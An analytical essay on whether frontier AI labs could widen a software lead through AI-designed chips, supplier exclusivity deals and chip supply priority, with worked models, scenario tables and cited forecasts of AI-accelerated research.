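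So far, different teams using different methods have often reached similar results. When AlphaEvolve improved an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU, ordinary design software found the same saving later in the process. Jalapeño roughly matches Rubin, which Nvidia designed separately. Chip designers all face the same physics and run similar models, so several of them are likely to find the most valuable improvements.

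Labs also help rival chip designers by selling access to their AI models. The best agent on Nvidia and ChipAgents' benchmark ran on a model from Anthropic, which other companies can also use for chip design. If Anthropic trains Claude to verify circuits and then sells the improved Claude, other chip teams will get a better verifier too. A lab could keep its strongest chip-design model for itself, but it would lose revenue, and a competitor might release something similar a few months later. Holding a model back for a short time would lose the lab little revenue and could still let it finish one design before its rivals had the same help.

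### Could a lab demand exclusivity?

A lab can't improve manufacturing without a partner. To develop a better process, its AI would need measurements from real wafers, which TSMC treats as some of its most valuable secrets. To improve lithography, it would need ASML's knowledge of its machines. Either supplier would then want to sell the result to all its customers.

OpenAI has already made this kind of trade by helping AMD improve its GPUs. Anthropic uses AMD GPUs, so OpenAI's AI may soon be improving Anthropic's hardware. OpenAI has a reason to accept this because it can profit when AMD sells more chips, even to its competitors. In October 2025, AMD agreed to let OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each if OpenAI installs enough AMD chips and AMD's share price rises far enough.

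A lab trying to outrun its rivals would want exclusive use of its improvement. Suppose its AI finds a way to get 20% more computing from each of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, and TSMC could charge 10% more for them. TSMC's 3-nanometre revenue is at most about $48 billion a year, so offering the improvement to every customer would bring in up to $4.8 billion more a year. If the lab buys a tenth of the wafers and gets exclusive use, TSMC gives up as much as $4.3 billion a year in extra revenue from its other customers.

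The largest labs could afford to pay that, but they would also have to compensate TSMC for lost business. Apple, Nvidia and the other customers would learn that TSMC was willing to give a competitor better transistors. If they moved a tenth of TSMC's business to Samsung and Intel, TSMC would lose another $12 billion a year. The lab would then have to offer about $17 billion a year for a 20% improvement, and its rivals could offer TSMC money to refuse.

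Nvidia has even less reason to agree to sell a better chip to only one lab. If a lab's AI helped Nvidia design a chip worth 10% more to customers, raising prices by 10% across its $216 billion of annual revenue would bring in about $22 billion more a year. An exclusive deal would also push the other labs towards TPUs. Most labs that could offer Nvidia such help are designing chips to replace Nvidia's.

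The lab's bargaining position depends on how far ahead its AI is. If another lab could use its own model to find the same improvement six months later, TSMC would lose only six months by refusing, a short delay for a process that takes five to seven years to develop and bring into full production. TSMC could also ask two labs to bid for the work. But if one lab's AI were years ahead, TSMC might have to accept that lab's terms or do without the improvement.

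Past deals suggest that a supplier might accept chipmakers' money without giving them exclusive use of the results. When ASML needed money to develop EUV lithography in 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC contributed €1.38 billion to its research and bought 23% of its shares. ASML still said the results would be available to every chipmaker without restriction. Intel had the largest stake, at 15%, but TSMC used EUV machines in production years before Intel did.

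Suppliers have been more willing to give one customer early access or a customised process than to close a technology to everyone else. Apple reportedly took nearly all of TSMC's early 3-nanometre output. Intel received ASML's first High-NA machine, which prints finer patterns than earlier EUV tools, at the end of 2023, about a year before TSMC got one. TSMC also adapts its processes for large customers, and it made Nvidia's H100 on a version customised for Nvidia's chips.

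Competition law would be another obstacle to a permanent exclusive deal. TSMC and ASML are so dominant that regulators in several countries would probably investigate if either gave one lab exclusive use of an important technology. But an investigation could take years, and a lab might need the advantage for only a year or two.

A lab that gave TSMC valuable help could realistically ask for early access and a larger share of the output. If it got the 20% improvement a year before its rivals, the new chips it received that year would do 20% more work than they otherwise would, but its older chips wouldn't improve. A year later, its rivals' new chips would have the same transistors.

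## How much hardware could add to a software lead

New chips improve only part of a lab's fleet, meaning all the AI chips it runs. A simple model of the lead therefore has to include how good the new chips are, how much of the fleet they replace, and what the rival buys in the meantime:

lead in effective compute = software ratio × hardware ratio

The software ratio compares how much work each lab's software gets out of the same chip. The hardware ratio is the leader's total hardware divided by the rival's. If both labs start with equal fleets and each replaces a share of its old chips, each lab's hardware grows by this factor:

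hardware gain = 1 + share replaced × (new chip's performance ÷ old chip's performance − 1)

### A worked example

Suppose the leader's software is 3 times as efficient as its rival's. The leader's AI designs a chip 1.5 times as good as the old one, and the leader replaces 30% of its fleet. Its hardware gain is 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.15. The rival can't get that chip, but it replaces 30% of its own fleet with merchant chips 1.3 times as good as the old ones, so its hardware gain is 1 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 1.09. The hardware ratio is 1.15 ÷ 1.09, or about 1.06, and the total lead rises from 3 to about 3.2.

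So a chip that is 50% better widens the lead by only about 6%. Old chips still make up 70% of the leader's fleet, and the rival's merchant chips offset more than half of the leader's gain.

The effect is larger if the leader's chips improve faster in every generation. If both labs replace their fleets three times, with the leader's chip improving 1.5-fold each time and the merchant chip 1.3-fold, the hardware ratio reaches (1.5 ÷ 1.3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 1.5, and the total lead is 4.6. But if each generation takes nine months to design and two years for everything after that, three in a row would take more than eight years.

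OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, will add much less than this at first. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI began 2026 with 2 gigawatts of computing and Anthropic with slightly less, and that both would end the year above 5 gigawatts. OpenAI's next goal for Jalapeño is 100 megawatts, which is at most 2% of that year-end total. If Jalapeño does 1.5 times as much work per watt as the chips around it, OpenAI's total computing rises by about 1%.

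### Supply, delay and diffusion

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The software ratio is 3 in every row.

| Case | Leader's gain | Rival's gain | Hardware ratio | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 3.2 |
| Rival can buy the leader's chip | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Rival gets no new chips | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 3.5 |
| Both labs replace 60% | 1.30 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 3.3 |
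| Leader replaces 60%, rival 30% | 1.30 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| Leader's chip is late, rival's is on time | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.92 | 2.8 |
| Leader's chip is 3 times as good as the old one | 1.60 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 4.4 |

Only the case in the last row changes the lead greatly, and no lab has come close to having a private chip that good. Among the more realistic cases, getting twice as many of the new chips as the rival helps most.

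Supply matters even more when fleets are growing. Suppose both labs start the year with 2 gigawatts, as OpenAI did, and suppliers have 6 gigawatts of new chips to divide between them. If each lab gets 3, the leader's better design gives it a hardware ratio of 1.10. If the leader gets 4 and the rival 2, the ratio is 1.74, or 1.57 if both labs buy the same merchant chips. Moving one gigawatt from the rival to the leader therefore adds several times as much to the leader's hardware advantage as the better design does.

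A delay to the leader's chip can turn the gain into a loss. The chip is 15% better than the merchant chip of the day (1.5 ÷ 1.3), but if merchant chips improve by 30% a year, a delay of six or seven months would erase that advantage. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, a delay of just over four months would do so. If the leader saw that its own chip was running late, it could buy merchant chips instead, provided it had kept its place in the queue for them.

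Over several generations, diffusion (how much of an improvement reaches rivals) matters most. After three full replacements, the hardware ratio is 3.4 if the rival never gets a better chip, 1.5 if it buys merchant chips, and 1 if it can buy the leader's. The 3.4 case is very unlikely as long as Nvidia and Google keep selling good chips to everyone.

The estimates so far hold the leader's advantage in chip design constant. If returns in the chip technology loop are high enough for progress to accelerate, the advantage should grow. Suppose it is 15% in the first generation, 30% in the second and 60% in the third. The hardware ratio is then 2.4 and the total lead is 7.2, though the leader would still have to wait years for the third chip.

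### How far apart the labs are now

People usually measure the gaps between real labs in months. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. If the rival keeps up that pace, the time it needs to reach the leader's present level is:

months behind = 12 × log<sub>10</sub>(lead)

A threefold software lead is worth 5.7 months. The new chips in the example add about eight days, and replacing the whole fleet three times adds a little over two months.

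Labs rarely stay ahead for long. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). By the formula, three months is a lead of about 1.8 to one, so the threefold lead in the example is already large by recent standards. However, a model's time at the top is an imperfect guide to its lab's lead, because the model that replaces it may come from the same lab.

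Competition also looks close on Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026) reports that four companies were within 25 points of one another in March 2026. Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI had 1,481, a gap that corresponds to Anthropic winning about 53% of votes between the two. But votes on everyday questions are a weak measure of who is better at AI research. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders that Anthropic had pulled ahead in late 2025 and early 2026, especially in coding agents.

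Companies with far less hardware also trail the leaders by only months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet the best Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, Epoch AI estimates, and since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) have trailed closed ones by about four months. A tenfold disadvantage in compute alone would put a developer a year behind. Followers seem to make up part of that gap by copying published ideas, hiring experienced people, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. If they can make up for that much missing hardware, they can also make up for a hardware ratio of 1.06.

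The gap between labs could be wider than the gap between their public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the forecaster Peter Wildeford notes that labs have stronger models they haven't released and run them with far more compute than customers can use. Rivals can't copy these models without access to them.

Still, a lead of a few months is much shorter than the roughly two years between a chip's tape-out and its large-scale use. A chip that taped out on the day o1 took the lead would have reached large-scale use more than a year and a half after that lead ended. A lab can't realistically protect a lead that short with hardware it starts designing after pulling ahead. It has to start the chip before it knows whether it will be ahead, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño.

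### Software could decide the race first

A lab might escape its rivals without any new chips, so slow factories don't rule out escape. If AI takes over software research, each improvement could reach the next model within months, and the leader might be too far ahead to catch before its first AI-designed chip left the fab. Forethought similarly argues that even if AI automated chip research and software research on the same day, software could drive the vast majority of progress because its feedback is quicker.

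This argument became much harder to dismiss in November 2026, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

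Researchers must have sped up by much more than that to double overall progress, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The argument goes roughly like this:

- Effective compute depends on training compute as well as software. If software alone caused the doubling, it must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty.
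- Software research needs experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally, research labour must rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
- The easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings the necessary increase to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's own staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

A lasting difference in the speed of software progress would soon far exceed anything hardware could add. Suppose the rival's software triples in efficiency every year, while the leader progresses twice as fast, with a ninefold gain each year. The ratio of the leader's software efficiency to the rival's then triples annually, rising from 3 to 27 in two years. By then, a chip that taped out at the start would just be reaching large volumes, and it would add 6%.

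But METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has opened such a gap. OpenAI is using more AI too. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the OpenAI researchers who used internal coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. If both labs speed up equally, the software ratio stays at 3, and the rival reaches the leader's present level in half the time. When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress was 1.4 times as fast as before. That isn't clear evidence that Anthropic's rivals are slower, because METR thinks the difference may come from how benchmarks measured Anthropic's models.

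Experts disagree about whether software can advance much further on its own in the time it takes to make a chip. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. A chip that tapes out in December 2026 and takes two years to reach large volumes would arrive just before 2029. By either estimate, new chip designs have a substantial chance of coming too late.

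### Whether software would stall without more chips

The main reply is that software research also needs compute. AI researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and a thousand clever assistants can't run a thousand experiments at once on computers that are already busy. Economists describe this kind of limit with a formula that combines two inputs. With equal weights, and with today's compute, thinking and speed of progress all set to 1, it is:

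speed = (½ × compute<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × thinking<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The number ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, even unlimited thinking can't push software progress above 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup> times its present speed. One estimate from American manufacturing puts ρ at −0.4, which would make the cap about 6 times the present speed. At −0.2 the cap is 32 times, at −0.1 it is 1,024 times, and at zero there is no cap.

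Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that estimates from manufacturing are too pessimistic for AI. More efficient algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Labs can also test ideas on smaller models. The manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment changed about twofold, so they are weak evidence about a thousandfold change. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so that a shortage of compute would slow progress only late in the process. Even so, he gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year.

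Data from the labs haven't settled how well research labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of the economists' model to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got conflicting answers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that allowing for compute shortages cuts the returns to software research to about a third. That puts r for software below one, too low for the software loop to accelerate by itself.

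Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast discussion, gives the Transformer and mixture of experts as examples. An automated researcher with a small experiment budget might try such an idea, see almost no benefit, and discard it.

Cotra's calculation also suggests that compute matters a lot already. If ten times as much research labour is needed to double progress, thinking is a long way from replacing experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, goes further. When AI makes researchers faster, a lab has a strong reason to give them more computers. Allowing for this, Tadepalli finds that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. The calculation uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

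(research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

Better chips also speed up the search for better software, which makes hardware more valuable than the simple model implied. With a hardware ratio of 1.06, the leader would do software research only 2% faster than its rival. With a ratio of 1.5, reached after three full replacements, it would do that research about 21% faster. If software efficiency normally triples each year, this 21% advantage would widen the software ratio by about 26% a year, on top of the direct gain from the chips.

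Chips that everyone can buy might also help the leader, for example if it had a secret algorithm whose advantage grew with scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew about fourfold with 30 times the compute. If the secret algorithm's advantage grew at the same rate, doubling both labs' compute would raise the software ratio from 3 to 4. That would matter far more than the private chip in the example, but the estimate rests on very small experiments, and the rival could end the advantage by discovering the algorithm.

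If software progress did stall, labs couldn't make up for it for long by buying more computing capacity. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the capacity the world adds in 2026. Even if they took all of it, their yearly additions would grow just over threefold, and only once. To increase them further, Epoch AI notes, the overall build-out would have to speed up, and AI companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on it. The race would then depend mostly on factories, and the leader would have to deal with the suppliers it shares with its rivals.

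### Three scenarios, and who holds power in them

How these pieces fit together depends on how far software can go before it stalls. Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible.

| Scenario | What software does | What chips do |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Never accelerates enough by itself, even with help from better chip technology | AI and robots build more factories. Progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up over time |
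| Bumpy | Improves rapidly, then slows after about a thousandfold gain | Chip loops take over later, starting fairly slowly |
| Rapid | Improves at least a millionfold within months | AI shortens manufacturing delays, so the chip loops start fast, before software slows |

The rapid scenario requires that software can still improve a great deal. Forethought estimates that it could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude (a trillionfold), with large uncertainty. Five of these would bring AI's learning efficiency up to a human's, and the other seven would take it beyond. James Tillman, also at Forethought, doubts an estimate of how far AI could surpass the brain. The estimate implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

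Forethought also expects power to spread more widely as progress comes to depend on more of the supply chain. If progress needs only better software, control would most likely stay in the United States, perhaps at a single company. If it needs better chip technology, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence through their suppliers. If it needs vast numbers of new factories, China and the Gulf states may matter more.

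This claim is convincing for the gradual scenario, in which software leads would stay modest, chips would arrive slowly, and rivals would buy many of their chips from the same companies as the leader. Each supplier could also refuse to serve a lab that it or its government thought dangerous.

In the bumpy scenario, the suppliers gain their influence late. Suppose the leader's software improves a thousandfold before it stalls, while its rival's improves only tenfold. The rival would then need 100 times as many chips as the leader to cancel the difference, so supplying both labs equally would leave the leader ahead. TSMC and ASML could still restrain the leader by withholding new chips and machines, but they would have to act together with other suppliers, at a time when the leader was probably their richest customer. During the slow period that follows, the long wait for chips would give rivals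 time to copy some of the leader's software.

The claim is weakest in the rapid scenario, because a leader that became vastly more capable on its existing chips might not need the suppliers' cooperation until it was already too far ahead to catch. So dependence on chips spreads power most reliably when it starts early, before software has produced a very large lead.

### Using a software lead to get more hardware

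The leader could gain a hardware advantage without designing a better chip, by using its software lead to get more chips or get them sooner.

The most ordinary way to turn a software lead into more compute is to make money from it. In OpenAI's flywheel, better models attract customers, and the lab can spend the revenue on compute. Frontier companies' revenue has been growing 4–5 times a year and their compute 3–4 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. If a software lead brought in enough money to rent an extra gigawatt of compute, the lab could benefit within months, without waiting for a tape-out. But Google could outspend most rivals for years, even with slightly worse models.

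The leader could also offer its AI's help to a supplier in return for priority. If it got 5 of the 6 gigawatts in the earlier example and its rival got 1, the hardware ratio would be 2.9 with the leader's own chip and 2.6 with merchant chips. The total lead would be between 7.7 and 8.6. This is the largest effect a lab could plausibly get from hardware within a year or two, and nearly all of it comes from having more chips. It depends on suppliers agreeing to leave a large customer short of chips, which they have good commercial reasons to refuse.

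Faster manufacturing would add to the lead more slowly. If the leader's AI cut the time after tape-out from 24 months to 12, and design took nine months, its chips would improve by 49% a year while its rival's improved by 29%. The leader's hardware advantage would grow by about 15% a year, reaching a ratio of 1.5 after three years. Even this gain depends on the foundry using the faster methods only for the leader's chips. If it used them for all its customers, the leader's rivals would speed up too.

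A very large software lead could make all these routes easier. 80,000 Hours imagines a lab that starts with 10 million AI workers and makes three years of software progress in one year, after which it can run about 270 million workers on the same chips. The lab could then put them to work expanding chip production, which 80,000 Hours expects to take five to 20 years. By then, the lab's software would already have put it far ahead, and the new factories would mainly make its lead harder to reverse.
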